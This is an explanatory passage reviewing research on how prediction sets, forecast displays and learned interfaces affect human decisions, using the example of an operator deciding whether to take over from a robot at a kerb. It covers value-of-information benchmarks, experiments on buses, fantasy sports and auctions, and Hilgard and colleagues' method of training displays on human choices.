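People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three answers in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, they got 59.1 per cent right with conformal sets and 55.4 per cent with three answers. The sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, so the improvement could have come from the shorter list, from seeing how uncertain the model was, or from both. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, but they did not consistently make people faster.

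The model's best guess was more accurate than people who were shown sets of possible answers on both the emotion task, where it was right 67.2 per cent of the time, and the name task. If accuracy were all that mattered, using the model alone would have been better for those two tasks.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit of conformal sets depended on the image. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 labels. Participants saw no predictions, the model's top prediction, its top ten, or a conformal set, and could search for labels that were not shown. Most of the photographs had artificial blur, snow or frost, unlike the images used to set the cut-off for the conformal sets.

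On distorted images that were still easy for the model, people were right about 80 per cent of the time with sets, 86 per cent with ten guesses and 90 per cent with one guess, although all three displays always contained the true label. The order changed on distorted images that were hard for the model.

| Average set size | No predictions | Best guess | Ten guesses | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
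| 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

With sets of about 30 labels, people did much better than with any other display. With sets of about 91, they did no better than people with no predictions, but they avoided the harm done by the shorter lists. The sets had an advantage because they contained the true label for 90 per cent of these images, while the ten guesses contained it for 60 per cent in the first row and 20 per cent in the second. The guarantee does not hold for distorted images, so the 90 per cent depended on which images were chosen. Zhang and colleagues report that it tended to be around 80 per cent in other selections.

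A set that contains the correct answer can also contain unlikely ones, which an operator would have to spend time ruling out. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets for cervical screening images with the answers that several experts considered possible. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

### Whether people should be free to choose outside the set

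Researchers disagree about whether people should have to choose from the set of answers they are shown. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who sorted noisy images into 16 categories. The strict version required them to choose from the set, while the lenient version also let them pick "Other" and give a different answer. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive setting of the cut-off. On their own, people got 76.0 per cent of the images right and the classifier got 84.8 per cent.

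*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains why people should be restricted to answers in the set. If they can choose other answers, good results depend on their learning when to do so, which is hard. In the 2023 experiment, people who could choose any answer gave fewer correct answers when the set omitted the right one than wrong answers when the set contained it. These counts overstate the case for restriction because some of the wrong answers were in the set, and restriction would not have prevented them, so the direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence.

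Restricting people to the set can also cause harm that average accuracy hides. A person who would have been right alone must be wrong if the set leaves out the true answer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) treats this as a harm that designers should limit, even when the system helps on average. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that organisations often keep a person involved because that person may have information the model lacks. For example, an operator who has just heard a child's voice over the robot's microphone should not have to choose between "bag" and "dog".

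The experiments fit this explanation. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's participants saw the same images as a classifier that was more accurate than they were, and new images resembled past ones. In the bottom row of Zhang and colleagues' table, unaided people were right 52 per cent of the time. Forcing them to choose from the model's ten guesses would have limited their accuracy to at most 20 per cent.

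Newer work restricts people's choice of actions instead of labels, which is closer to supervising a robot. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. At each turn, an AI agent narrowed the possible actions, and the player had to choose from those left. Players with this help did about 30 per cent better than players without it and over 2 per cent better than the agent alone. These results show that people choosing from a restricted set can improve on an agent that plays better than unaided people, but they don't show how players would have done if the agent's suggestions had been optional.

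In KnowNo, the operator picks from the list but can also stop the robot. When a robot is at the kerb, its operator could similarly be required to choose from a short list of manoeuvres but always be able to halt the robot or take over. This would keep most of the benefit of a short list, provided operators did not halt the robot too often.

### Whether a set answers the kerb operator's question

The kerb operator needs to know whether the chance of failure exceeds 10 per cent. A prediction set for this question has only two possible members, "success" and "failure". Calibrated probabilities suit someone who wants the best average score. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved that someone who instead wants to be, say, 90 per cent sure of scoring at least a certain amount loses nothing by using a well-designed set. That person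 should pick the action whose worst result, across the outcomes in the set, is least bad.

Under this rule, the operator at the kerb lets the robot proceed if the set contains only "success". If it also contains "failure", the operator takes over, because taking over loses 10 points and proceeding could lose 100. The table shows the results of applying the rule to sets made by the standard method, assuming that the system is given the exact failure rates of 2, 5, 15 and 30 per cent and plenty of past cases.

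| Target | Kerbs where the set includes "failure" | Sets containing the truth | Average points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 87% | 13 |
| 90% | 30% | 94.5% | 8 |
| 95% | 15% and 30% | 98.25% | 6.75 |
| 99% | 5%, 15% and 30% | 99.5% | 8 |

With a 90 per cent target, the operator lets the robot proceed at the kerb where it fails 15 per cent of the time, despite having a 10 per cent threshold. This happens because the target limits how often the sets are wrong on average, while the threshold applies to each kerb. A target of 95 per cent happens to give the best possible decisions here, but it might not with a different mixture of kerbs. A designer who knew the failure rates well enough to choose the right target could display those rates instead.

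Like any yes-or-no forecast, the set also cannot suit every operator when their penalties differ. With the 95 per cent target, the set is the same at the two riskiest kerbs, but an operator who loses 20 points for a takeover should treat them differently. As Hullman and colleagues point out, a set does not show which of its members is more likely, so someone who cares about the average score has no single best way to use it.

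An operator who cares more about avoiding bad outcomes may still find an average guarantee too weak. Suppose the operator takes over at half of all crossings and never fails, while the robot fails at 20 per cent of the others. The overall failure rate is then 10 per cent, half the rate when the robot proceeds. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action chosen, but this leads to larger sets or more cautious actions in borderline cases.

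Sets are better suited to showing what the object might be. "Dog or child" is a useful message even without probabilities, because the robot should wait in either case. "Bag or child" would give the operator a reason to look again before deciding. The operator would still need to see the chance of a bad outcome beside the list to judge whether to take over. Neither Cresswell and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested that combination, since both showed conformal sets without the model's confidence in each answer.

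## What a display is worth to a decision

A company that displays its robot's predicted chance of failure will want to know how much the number improves operators' decisions. An operator's score alone cannot show this, because the operator might have earned some of it without the display, and some of the loss might have been unavoidable. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares people's scores with those of a *rational agent*, an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each outcome follows each signal and always picks the action with the best average score.

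### The best scores with and without the display

The calculation starts from a *decision problem*, which consists of the uncertain states, the information shown, the possible actions and the score for each action in each state. At the kerb, the state y is whether the robot would fail if it went ahead, and the signal x is the chance of failure shown on the display. The action a is either to let the robot proceed or to take over. The score S(a, y) is 0 for a successful crossing, −100 for a failure and −10 for a takeover.

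The *rational baseline* is the best average score possible without seeing the display. With E standing for an average and maxₐ for the choice of the best action, it is

R₀ = maxₐ E[S(a, y)].

Without the display, the ideal operator knows only that the robot fails at 13 per cent of kerbs overall. Letting it proceed scores −13 on average and taking over scores −10, so the baseline is −10.

The *rational benchmark* is the best average score possible with perfect use of the display:

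R = E[maxₐ E[S(a, y) | x]].

Here the operator picks the best action for each signal x, and the outer average runs over all signals. The best scores at the four kinds of kerb are −2, −5, −10 and −10, which average −6.75.

The *value of information* is the difference between the two:

Δ = R − R₀ = −6.75 − (−10) = 3.25 points per crossing.

Even perfect use of this display leaves some failures. Someone who knew in advance which crossings would fail would take over only at those 13 per cent and lose 1.3 points on average. That is not the benchmark for operators, because they cannot predict which crossings will fail from a failure rate.

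A signal can also be informative but have no value, if it never changes what the operator should do. Suppose the display plays one video clip, drawn at random from a perfectly calibrated forecast, and the operator has no other way to tell the kerbs apart. The chance that the robot will fail is about 22 per cent after a clip of a failure and 11.6 per cent after a clip of a success. Both figures are above the operator's threshold of 10 per cent, so the operator should take over whatever the clip shows.

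### What changes the value

The same display is worth different amounts to operators who face different penalties. In the table, the four kerbs and the 100-point penalty for a failure stay the same, but the points lost per takeover vary.

| Points lost per takeover | Best score without the display | Best score with it | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | −10 | −6.75 | 3.25 |
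| 13 | −13 | −8.25 | 4.75 |
| 20 | −13 | −10.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 | −13 | −13 | 0 |

The operator should take over at every kerb if the penalty for a takeover is 1 point, and at no kerb if it is 40 points. The display is most valuable when the penalty is 13 points, where an operator without it would have no reason to prefer taking over to not taking over, or the reverse.

Kale (2025), in *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid*, argues that researchers can generalise only so far from an experiment on graphs, because a graph that improves decisions under one set of payoffs may not do so under another, even if people read it equally well both times. Kale divides a decision into interpreting the display and valuing the possible actions, and finds that research on graphs has mostly studied interpretation. Outside experiments, people may not know the payoffs. Kale's example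 is a study in which people labelled medical images for cancer diagnosis without being told how serious each kind of error would be.

A display's value also depends on which actions the operator can take. Suppose the operator has a third option, a slow crossing, which loses 2 points for the delay and halves the chance of failure. Without the display, the best policy is now to cross slowly every time, which averages −8.5. With the exact failure rates, the best average is −6.5, so the display's value falls to 2 points. To average −6.5, the operator lets the robot proceed normally at the safest kerb, orders a slow crossing at the next two and takes over at the worst. A simpler report of "3.5 per cent" or "22.5 per cent" was as good as the exact rates when there were two actions, but it now gives a best average of only −6.75, because the extra action lets the operator use finer distinctions.

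The display's value also depends on what the operator already knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which applies the same definitions to explanations of AI decisions, includes a benchmark for a person who sees two signals together. If the camera picture already lets the kerb operator tell the two safer kinds of kerb from the two riskier ones, the best score with the picture alone is −6.75, and adding the failure rate does not improve it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI system's advice alone from its value when combined with what the person knows. A more accurate forecasting program therefore may not be more useful to an operator, since its improvements may come at kerbs the operator could already judge.

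Wu and colleagues compare displays by *information loss*, the share of Δ that each display loses relative to the one with the highest benchmark. At the kerb, "most likely outcome: success" loses 100 per cent of the value. A report that groups the 5 and 15 per cent kerbs together loses 38 per cent. The grades "good", "good", "fair" and "bad" lose nothing, because the ideal operator knows which failure rates each grade stands for. A real operator may not know this, so a display with no information loss can still mislead people.

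### Scoring a real operator

The *behavioural score*, B, is the average score of the actions an operator actually takes. The *behavioural value of information* is B − R₀, the score minus the baseline, which Wu and colleagues set to zero if B is below R₀. Dividing this value by Δ gives the share of the display's value that the operator obtained.

An operator who takes over only at the 30 per cent kerb scores −2, −5, −15 and −10 at the four kerbs, for an average of −8. That is 2 points above the baseline, or 62 per cent of the 3.25 points available. An operator who never takes over averages −13, 3 points below the baseline.

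No one can beat the baseline in the long run without information, so a score above it shows that the operator got something useful from the display. An operator who scores below it may also have got information from the display but misread what it meant. Suppose the display colours the two safer kerbs green and the two riskier ones red, and an operator who has the colours backwards takes over at green and lets the robot proceed at red. This operator tells the safer kerbs from the riskier ones perfectly, but averages −16.25, the worst score possible with these colours.

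To detect cases like this, Wu and colleagues calculate a *calibrated behavioural score*, K. They treat the operator's action as a signal to the ideal decision-maker, who sees only what the operator did, knows how often the robot fails in such cases, and chooses the best response a′:

K = E[maxₐ′ E[S(a′, y) | a]].

The outer average is over the operator's actions. For an operator who has the colours backwards, the ideal decision-maker would reverse every action and score −6.75.

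The calibrated score divides the operator's total loss into two parts:

belief loss = (R − K) / Δ,  optimisation loss = (K − B) / Δ.

*Belief loss* is the score people lose because they do not tell apart cases that the display distinguishes. *Optimisation loss* is the score they lose because they do not act well on the information their responses show they picked up.

| When the operator takes over | B | K | Share of value obtained | Belief loss | Optimisation loss |
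|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 15% and 30% | −6.75 | −6.75 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Only at 30% | −8 | −8 | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Never | −13 | −10 | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Only at 2% and 5% | −16.25 | −6.75 | 0% | 0% | 292% |

The losses are percentages of the display's value, and they can exceed 100 per cent because an operator who acts badly can lose more than that value. The operator who never takes over has the maximum belief loss because an action that is always the same carries no information about the kerb. The operator in the last row has no belief loss and needs only to learn what the colours mean.

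### What two possible actions conceal

The second row of the table may be wrong to attribute all of that operator's loss to belief. The operator may have failed to distinguish the 15 per cent kerb from the safer ones, or may have read "15 per cent" correctly and decided that the risk was acceptable. The calculation can't distinguish these errors because its only evidence about the operator is the action, which is the same in both cases.

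In a choice between two actions, anyone who beats the baseline has zero optimisation loss. Calibration could improve their score only by replacing one action with the other wherever they chose it, or by swapping the two. Replacing one would mean taking the same action every time, which cannot beat the baseline, so it cannot improve a score that does. If swapping the two helped, replacing at least one of them alone would also help, which has just been ruled out.

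The researcher can see the difference by asking operators how likely the robot is to fail, as well as what they would do. The researcher can then calculate two more scores. The first applies the 10 per cent rule to the operator's estimates as given. The second applies the same rule after replacing each estimate with the true failure rate in the cases where the operator gave it. The table compares three operators who all take over only at the 30 per cent kerb.

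| Estimates at the four kerbs | Score of decisions | Score of estimates at face value | Score of estimates after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 15 and 30% | −8 | −6.75 | −6.75 |
| 2, 5, 8 and 30% | −8 | −8 | −6.75 |
| 5, 5, 5 and 30% | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The first operator read the display correctly but chose badly. The second noticed that the third kerb was different but underestimated its risk. The third could not tell the three safer kerbs apart. The first needs a reminder of the consequences, the second needs a correction to how the number is shown, and the third needs a display that distinguishes the kerbs more clearly. If the company looked only at their decisions, it would treat all three operators the same.

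This works only if the estimates are honest and careful. Wu and colleagues describe *proper* scoring rules, under which people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, is one such rule. Paying people by the points they score at the kerb would be less informative, since estimates of 11 per cent and 90 per cent both lead to a takeover and would earn the same. A wider choice of actions also helps, because an operator who orders a slow crossing at one kerb and takes over at another has shown that the two kerbs look different to them.

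In their wildfire experiments, Fygenson and colleagues told participants the payoffs and how to interpret the forecasts, so the decision problem was complete, but they recorded only whether people shut off the circuit. The "low confidence" label discouraged shut-offs at high forecast risk, but the choices alone cannot show whether people lowered their estimate of the risk or kept the estimate and required a higher risk before acting.

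*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides losses in a way that does not depend on beliefs. *Reliance loss* comes from following an AI system too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. The operator who takes over only at the 30 per cent kerb lets the robot proceed at 75 per cent of crossings. The best possible score at that rate is −8, which comes from letting it proceed at the three safer kerbs. This operator already does that, so their whole loss is reliance loss. The company would learn that the operator should take over more often, but not why they don't.

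### The bus experiment

Fernandes and colleagues tested how people decide when to leave for a bus, using the kind of forecasts that Kay and colleagues had tested for readability. Their analysis covered 408 people, who each made 40 decisions with one kind of display. Some saw only one predicted time. Others saw an interval, a density curve with or without a marked interval, a dotplot with 20 or 50 dots, or a curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment. Three groups read text that gave a time and a 60, 85 or 99 per cent chance that the bus would arrive then or later.

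In each of three scenarios, participants earned coins for time on an activity before leaving and for time at their destination, and lost coins for time waiting at the bus stop. Before brunch with friends, for example, a minute of television at home earned 8 coins, a minute at brunch earned 14, and a minute at the stop cost 14. Anyone who missed the bus waited for a later one. Fernandes and colleagues based these amounts on a survey of ten regular bus riders. After each decision, participants saw when a simulated bus came and how many coins they had earned. The coins became a cash bonus.

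The researchers scored each choice by its average payoff over all possible arrival times, as a share of the best average payoff available, so that luck did not affect the result. By the last decision, people with the 50-dot plot reached about 97 per cent of the best payoff, 5 percentage points more than people with a single predicted time (95 per cent interval 2 to 8 points). Their choices were also more consistent. People with the curve for catching the bus did nearly as well.

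Text displays helped less consistently. People shown the 60 or 99 per cent version did nearly as well as those shown the 20-dot plot, but people shown the 85 per cent version did little better than those shown a single predicted time, and they hardly improved with practice. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may treat 85 and 99 per cent as about the same, and that no single probability suits every balance of costs.

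Wu and colleagues calculated that a person who never looked at the forecast could have come close to the 97 per cent figure by waiting the same well-chosen number of minutes before going to the stop every time.

| Scenario | Best payoff without the forecast | Best payoff with it | First as a share of second | Share of the forecast's value obtained at 97% of the best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
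| Brunch | 1,078.7 | 1,171.8 | 92% | 62% |
| Festival | 767.5 | 852.0 | 90% | 70% |
| Museum | 1,850.2 | 1,919.4 | 96% | 17% |

The last column is calculated from the two payoffs, in coins. A score of 97 per cent would be good at the festival but poor at the museum, where ignoring the forecast earns 96 per cent. People who saw only a single predicted time ended at about 92 per cent, roughly what a fixed choice would have earned.

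This also meant that participants had little reason to study the forecasts. Perfect use of them would have added only about 2 to 7 per cent to a participant's total pay, including the guaranteed payment. The wildfire task gave a much stronger incentive. Always shutting off the circuit earns an average of 3 cents over 36 decisions, while perfect use of the forecasts earns 93 cents.

Wu and colleagues then used a statistical model of participants' choices to separate the two kinds of loss. Every display conveyed over 80 per cent of the available value in the brunch scenario, and all but the single predicted time conveyed at least 61 per cent in the festival scenario. Much of what people lost was optimisation loss. They changed their departure times with the forecast, so they had noticed the differences, but they left too early or too late to get the best payoff.

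The gap between how well people read a display and how well they decided with it was widest for intervals. People who saw intervals had the largest optimisation losses, and in the museum scenario they scored slightly below the baseline. An interval gives a range of likely arrival times, but the traveller still has to weigh waiting against the chance of missing the bus at each moment in that range. The curve for catching the bus shows that chance directly, and people who saw it had among the smallest optimisation losses.

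The re-analysis also changed the ranking of the displays. The 60 per cent text came first in two scenarios and the 85 per cent text in the third, while the 50-dot plot came fourth in two scenarios and eighth in one. The rankings differ partly because Wu and colleagues averaged over all 40 decisions, whereas Fernandes and colleagues ranked the displays by the last decision, after people had practised. Performance after practice seems more relevant for operators who will use a display every day.

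The new ranking also calls for caution because Wu and colleagues could match the original payoffs only to within 100 coins. The whole value of the forecast was between 69 and 93 coins, so an error of that size could easily reorder the displays. It is safer to conclude that a percentage of the best possible payoff means little unless we know what a person could earn without the display.

### The fantasy-sports experiment

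In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Matthew Kay and Jessica Hullman asked 622 people to estimate a probability and then make a decision from the same graph. Participants ran imaginary sports teams, and each graph showed the points a team might score with and without a new player, as intervals, animated outcomes, density curves or 20-dot plots. Participants saw their assigned graphs both with and without a line marking the average.

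Winning earned 3.17 million imaginary dollars, and hiring the player cost 1 million. The team had a 50 per cent chance of winning without the player. If its chance with the player was p, hiring was worthwhile when

3.17 × (p − 0.5) > 1,

which means when p exceeded about 81.5 per cent. Participants learned after each decision whether they had won, and the final balance determined their bonus.

The estimation question asked how many times out of 100 the team would score more points with the player than without. At the point where hiring became worthwhile, the right answer was 74. Participants received no payment for accurate estimates.

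People underestimated the player's effect with every graph. Without the added line, the average error was 8.6 percentage points with dotplots, 12.4 with density curves, 14.0 with animation and 14.8 with intervals. Dotplots therefore gave the best estimates, but density curves without the line led to the best hiring decisions overall. Many people who estimated poorly still made good decisions.

The spread of the distributions strongly affected decisions. With narrow distributions, people started hiring at about the right point on average, but with wide ones they were as likely as not to hire once the chance of winning reached about 72 per cent, well short of the correct 81.5 per cent. The same improvement in the odds puts wide distributions further apart on the screen. Of the 442 people who gave a usable account of their method, 62 per cent described judging the distance between the distributions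 without mentioning their spread, and only 8 per cent took the spread into account.

These accounts also help explain why animation did no better than intervals for estimation, although it had a large advantage for similar comparisons in the 2015 experiment on chemicals in seawater. Only 19 of the 121 people who saw animations and described their method used the simplest one, which was to count how often the new team came out ahead.

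Kale and colleagues concluded that reading a display accurately may not lead directly to good decisions. They suggested that people might weigh a probability differently when acting on it than when estimating it, an idea that goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They also acknowledged that paying participants only for their decisions might have caused the difference.

Wu and colleagues put both sets of answers on the same scale to examine this. The baseline was 1.57 million dollars per decision and the benchmark was 1.77 million. Perfect use of the graphs would have raised a participant's actual pay from $1.66 to $2.17, a much better incentive than in the bus experiment. People's hiring decisions scored above the baseline and fairly close to the benchmark.

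When Wu and colleagues applied the best hiring rule to each estimate as stated, the resulting decisions scored worse than people's actual decisions, and closer to the baseline. Calibrating the estimates raised their score considerably. For example, if a person said "60" whenever the right answer was 74, that number would still identify the case. Participants had taken in much of the information but struggled to express it as the number the question asked for. Given what they had taken in, their hiring decisions were nearly the best possible.

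The estimation question may partly explain why participants' estimates were poor when their decisions were good. Whether to hire depends on the chance of winning, which a reader can judge from how much of one distribution lies past the winning score. Participants were instead asked to estimate how often one team would outscore the other, which is harder to see and less relevant to the decision. Thirty-six per cent of them described judging the chance of winning. Some may have given that chance as their estimate, which would make their estimates poor and their decisions good even if they weighed probabilities the same way in both tasks.

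A company testing a kerb display should ask operators for the probability their decision depends on, such as "out of 100 crossings like this one, how many would fail?" If it instead asks how much riskier this kerb is than the last, operators could look confused even when they understand the risk well enough to act.

### Judging an option and choosing it

Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making*, did not find that decisions always suffered more errors than estimates, so their results don't support treating accurate reading of a display as an upper limit on how well people will decide. They gave 601 people in two experiments the same graphs, probabilities, costs and profits. Half the groups said which of five options was best, and the others chose one. The options were players for a sports team in one scenario and organisations that might deliver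 goods to war orphans in the other.

The first experiment was inconclusive, perhaps because many people got every answer right. In the second, which was harder, people asked to choose were slightly more accurate than people asked to judge, and less likely to pick doing nothing. The effects were modest and the two tasks differed only in their wording, so the experiments are weak evidence about operators who face real consequences. But they support the researchers' advice not to substitute judgements for decisions in a test.

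A far larger gap appeared in an auction experiment. Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline (*Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms*, 2025) had 704 people compete against a computer to sell an item that cost each of them 85 coins to supply. The lower bidder made the sale and was paid what they had bid. A higher bid meant more profit from a sale but a smaller chance of making one. One of three displays showed the chance of a sale at each bid. The other two showed the average profit at each bid for sellers with various costs, one as curves and the other as a coloured grid.

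People did better when the display showed average profits, because they no longer had to multiply each profit by its probability. Even with the best display, they made only about 64 per cent of the highest average profit. They scored below the rational baseline with all three displays. Their calibrated scores were only slightly above it, because many sellers bid close to their costs whatever the display showed. People in the bus experiment, by contrast, responded to the forecasts but timed their departures badly.

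Lack of practice does not fully explain this. In a second experiment, 240 people first trained in rounds where a bid always earned the displayed average profit. Those in the better training conditions reached around 70 per cent of the best profit. When profits depended on chance again, they fell to between 56 and 60 per cent, no better than the 62 per cent that untrained people reached with the same display in the first experiment.

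For the kerb, the auction result suggests showing the average loss from each action, such as "proceed: 15 points, take over: 10 points", beside the chance of failure, so that the operator would not have to work out the threshold. This would help only if the points reflected the operator's real losses, and the auction shows that some people would still choose the action with the worse score.

### People are not rational agents

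Wu and colleagues use an ideal decision-maker to mark the two ends of the scale on which they compare operators. No human resembles this ideal, but they argue that the comparison does not depend on resemblance, because the ideal is not a theory of how people decide. The kerb display is worth 3.25 points whether operators reason carefully, follow a rule of thumb or guess.

The baseline does not predict what people would do without the display either. An operator who ignored the display might not know that the robot fails at 13 per cent of kerbs, and might let the robot proceed every time. That operator could improve from −13 to −10 by using the display and still show no behavioural value of information. To measure how much the display helped, the company would have to compare operators who used it with similar operators who did not.

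The ideal decision-maker can also extract information that no traveller would find. In the bus experiment, every forecast had a different average arrival time, so someone who had memorised all the forecasts could identify the whole distribution from the average alone. By this standard, showing only a single predicted time lost no information, so the poor results of people who saw it count as their own errors rather than a fault in the display, though few designers would blame them.

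The objection is stronger when it concerns the score. In the auction, some people said they had recognised the most profitable bid but deliberately chose a lower one to make a sale more likely. If they valued the sale for its own sake, the framework counts something they wanted as a loss.

An operator who takes over at every kind of kerb except the safest averages −8, the same as one who takes over only at the most dangerous kind. Both get 62 per cent of the display's value. But the cautious operator has a failure at 0.5 per cent of crossings and the bold one at 5.5 per cent. The two are equally good only if a failure is ten times as bad as a takeover. If the company has set the penalty for a failure too low, it will train the cautious operator to take over less often when it should have encouraged that caution.

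## Learning a display from the decisions people make with it

The company can calculate what a kerb display is worth, but it still needs displays to compare. A computer could search for one by adjusting the display until people's decisions improve. *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for finding the display that leads people to the best decisions, even if a different one could be more useful to a machine.

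As before, write θ for the information the interface has about a case, and y for what happens. The interface mapping g has adjustable settings w and turns θ into the signal g_w(θ). A person who sees the signal takes the action h(g_w(θ)), where h stands for however that person gets from a signal to an action. If ℓ(y, a) is the loss from action a when the outcome is y, the task is to choose the settings w that minimise

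Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, h(g_w(θᵢ)))

over past cases i. Designers of an ordinary forecasting program leave h out. They minimise Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(θᵢ)), where f(θ) is the program's own answer, and show people that answer afterwards. The program's accuracy then improves decisions only as far as people follow it.

### Improving a display through a model of its users

A neural network learns by calculating how a small change in each setting would change the loss. Here the calculation has to pass through h, and nobody has a formula for a person. Hilgard and colleagues therefore use an *operator model*, a small neural network that imitates people's responses to signals. They repeat three steps:

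1. Show people some cases with the current display and record their decisions.
2. Fit the operator model to those decisions.
3. Keep the operator model fixed and adjust the display until the model's decisions have the lowest loss.

Suppose the kerb display is a bar, and the company decides how full to draw it by multiplying the chance of failure by a number, w. Operators take over whenever the bar is more than half full, but the company doesn't know this. Its operator model is one number, an estimate of the level above which operators take over. The company sets this estimate halfway between the fullest bar at which operators have let the robot proceed and the emptiest at which they have taken over.

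| Round | w | How full the bar is at the four kerbs | Operators take over at | Average points lost | New estimate of the switching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4, 10, 30 and 60% | The 30% kerb | 8 | 45% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 6, 16, 48 and 96% | The 30% kerb | 8 | 54% |
| 3 | 4 | 8, 20, 60 and 100% | The 15% and 30% kerbs | 6.75 | 54% |

After the first round, the company lengthens the bars so that the bar at the 15 per cent kerb extends past 45 per cent. Operators still let the robot proceed there, so the company raises its estimate and lengthens the bars again. By the third round, operators make the best possible decisions, although the estimate was never exactly right.

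An operator model can be useful even if it is wrong about people in general, because it only has to predict whether a small change to the current display would help. The company has to refit the model after each change, since the new display produces signals that the earlier records did not cover.

The starting display also matters. If w started at 1, no bar would be more than 30 per cent full and nobody would take over, so we could not tell from the records which way to change the bars. Hilgard and colleagues advise starting with a display that draws varied but consistent responses, because each human decision is expensive to collect. They also reused decisions from the previous round, and in one experiment they stopped each adjustment of the display once the operator model's uncertainty had doubled.

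### Scatterplots and faces

Their first experiment involved 12 computer science students. Each case was a cloud of 40 points in three dimensions, which formed an X or an O from one direction and looked like noise from most others. The interface chose a viewing direction and drew the cloud on a flat screen, and the student answered "X" or "O" without learning whether the answer was right. After every 15 clouds, the system refitted its model of that student and turned the view.

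Average accuracy rose from 68 per cent in the first round to 91 per cent in the fifth. Some views from which a computer could tell every X from every O made no sense to people, so a designer who aimed for machine accuracy might have chosen one of them. The final view usually showed a recognisable X or O, but occasionally it suited only the student who had trained it.

The experiment had no comparison group whose view stayed the same, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Each student's session also ended after their first perfect round of 15. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time has about a one in five chance of a perfect round, so this stopping rule probably inflates the final figure.

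In the second experiment, workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, made about 6,000 decisions on whether to approve loans, based on details of past loans. A computer-generated face appeared beside the details, and its expression depended on nine numbers for features such as happiness, trustworthiness and apparent age. The instructions said that the face represented a computer assistant, not the applicant, but did not explain how to read it. Hilgard and colleagues recruited new people for every round so that nobody's answers reflected practice with earlier faces.

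In the first round, the expressions were arbitrary, and people who saw them did worse than people who saw no face. They evidently responded to the signal before it carried any information, much as players of the grid game responded to random grades. After six rounds, people with the face were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for people without advice. People who saw a predicted probability did very slightly better than people with the face, and the prediction program alone scored 73 per cent. The face therefore took more effort than a plain number to achieve about the same result. Hilgard and colleagues had not expected the face to beat the number, because people with no expertise in lending tend to follow a machine's prediction. They wanted to learn whether such an abstract signal could help at all, and whether people would use it differently.

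### Informing people or steering them

The face might have come to signal only the answer, with a smile for "approve" and a frown for "deny". The training loss depends only on what people do, so it does not favor a display that gives them more information. In the kerb example, suppose a lamp turns red at the two riskier kerbs and green at the others. An operator who loses 10 points for each takeover does as well with the lamp as with the exact failure rates, but one who loses 20 would lose an extra 1.25 points per crossing by using the lamp.

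Hilgard and colleagues added a second training goal to stop the faces collapsing into two expressions, in which another network had to reconstruct the details of the loan from the face. This reduced accuracy somewhat. They tested the result by swapping faces between loans for which the operator model predicted the same decision. People became less accurate, which would not have happened if the faces had conveyed only "approve" or "deny".

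The faces therefore carried more than a yes or no. The swap doesn't rule out a single score, from "certainly deny" to "certainly approve", because it would also have mixed up strong and weak recommendations. Hilgard and colleagues observe that no single facial feature closely tracked people's decisions, but a score could be spread over several features. They also tried to reconstruct the loan details from the faces, and the results are better evidence that the faces carried more than a score. The reconstruction accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in interest rates and 57 per cent in loan length, though little of the variation in the other details.

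A more direct test would keep the display the same and change the decision people face, for example by making a bad loan five times as costly. People who had learned something about the loan could adapt, while people who had learned only which answer to give would repeat it. Another test would give people a relevant fact that the computer lacks and check whether they could combine it with the display.

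Hilgard and colleagues' third experiment simulated the use of such a fact, with no human participants. The simulated doctors judge the risk to emergency patients using a simple formula that weights diabetes, heart disease, race and income. They also know how long each patient's condition went untreated. The true risk depends on the two diseases and the delay. Race and income do not affect the risk, but they partly predict the delay, so a formula designed for machine accuracy gives them some weight.

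The researchers tried four rules for how doctors use what they know about the delay. The formula alone was right 89 per cent of the time.

| How the simulated doctors use the delay | Formula trained for machine accuracy | Formula trained on doctors' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Always | 67.4% | 100% |
| Less often when race or income has a large weight | 89.4% | 100% |
| The same, but they distinguish only long and short delays | 89.1% | 95.1% |

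Doctors who always added the delay did badly with the ordinary formula because they counted the delay twice, as the formula already accounted for it through race and income. When doctors were less likely to add the delay to a formula that gave race or income a large weight, the trained formula could omit both variables and leave the doctors to add the delay. The training data did not include the delay, but they included the true risk, from which the operator model could infer how doctors would use the delay.

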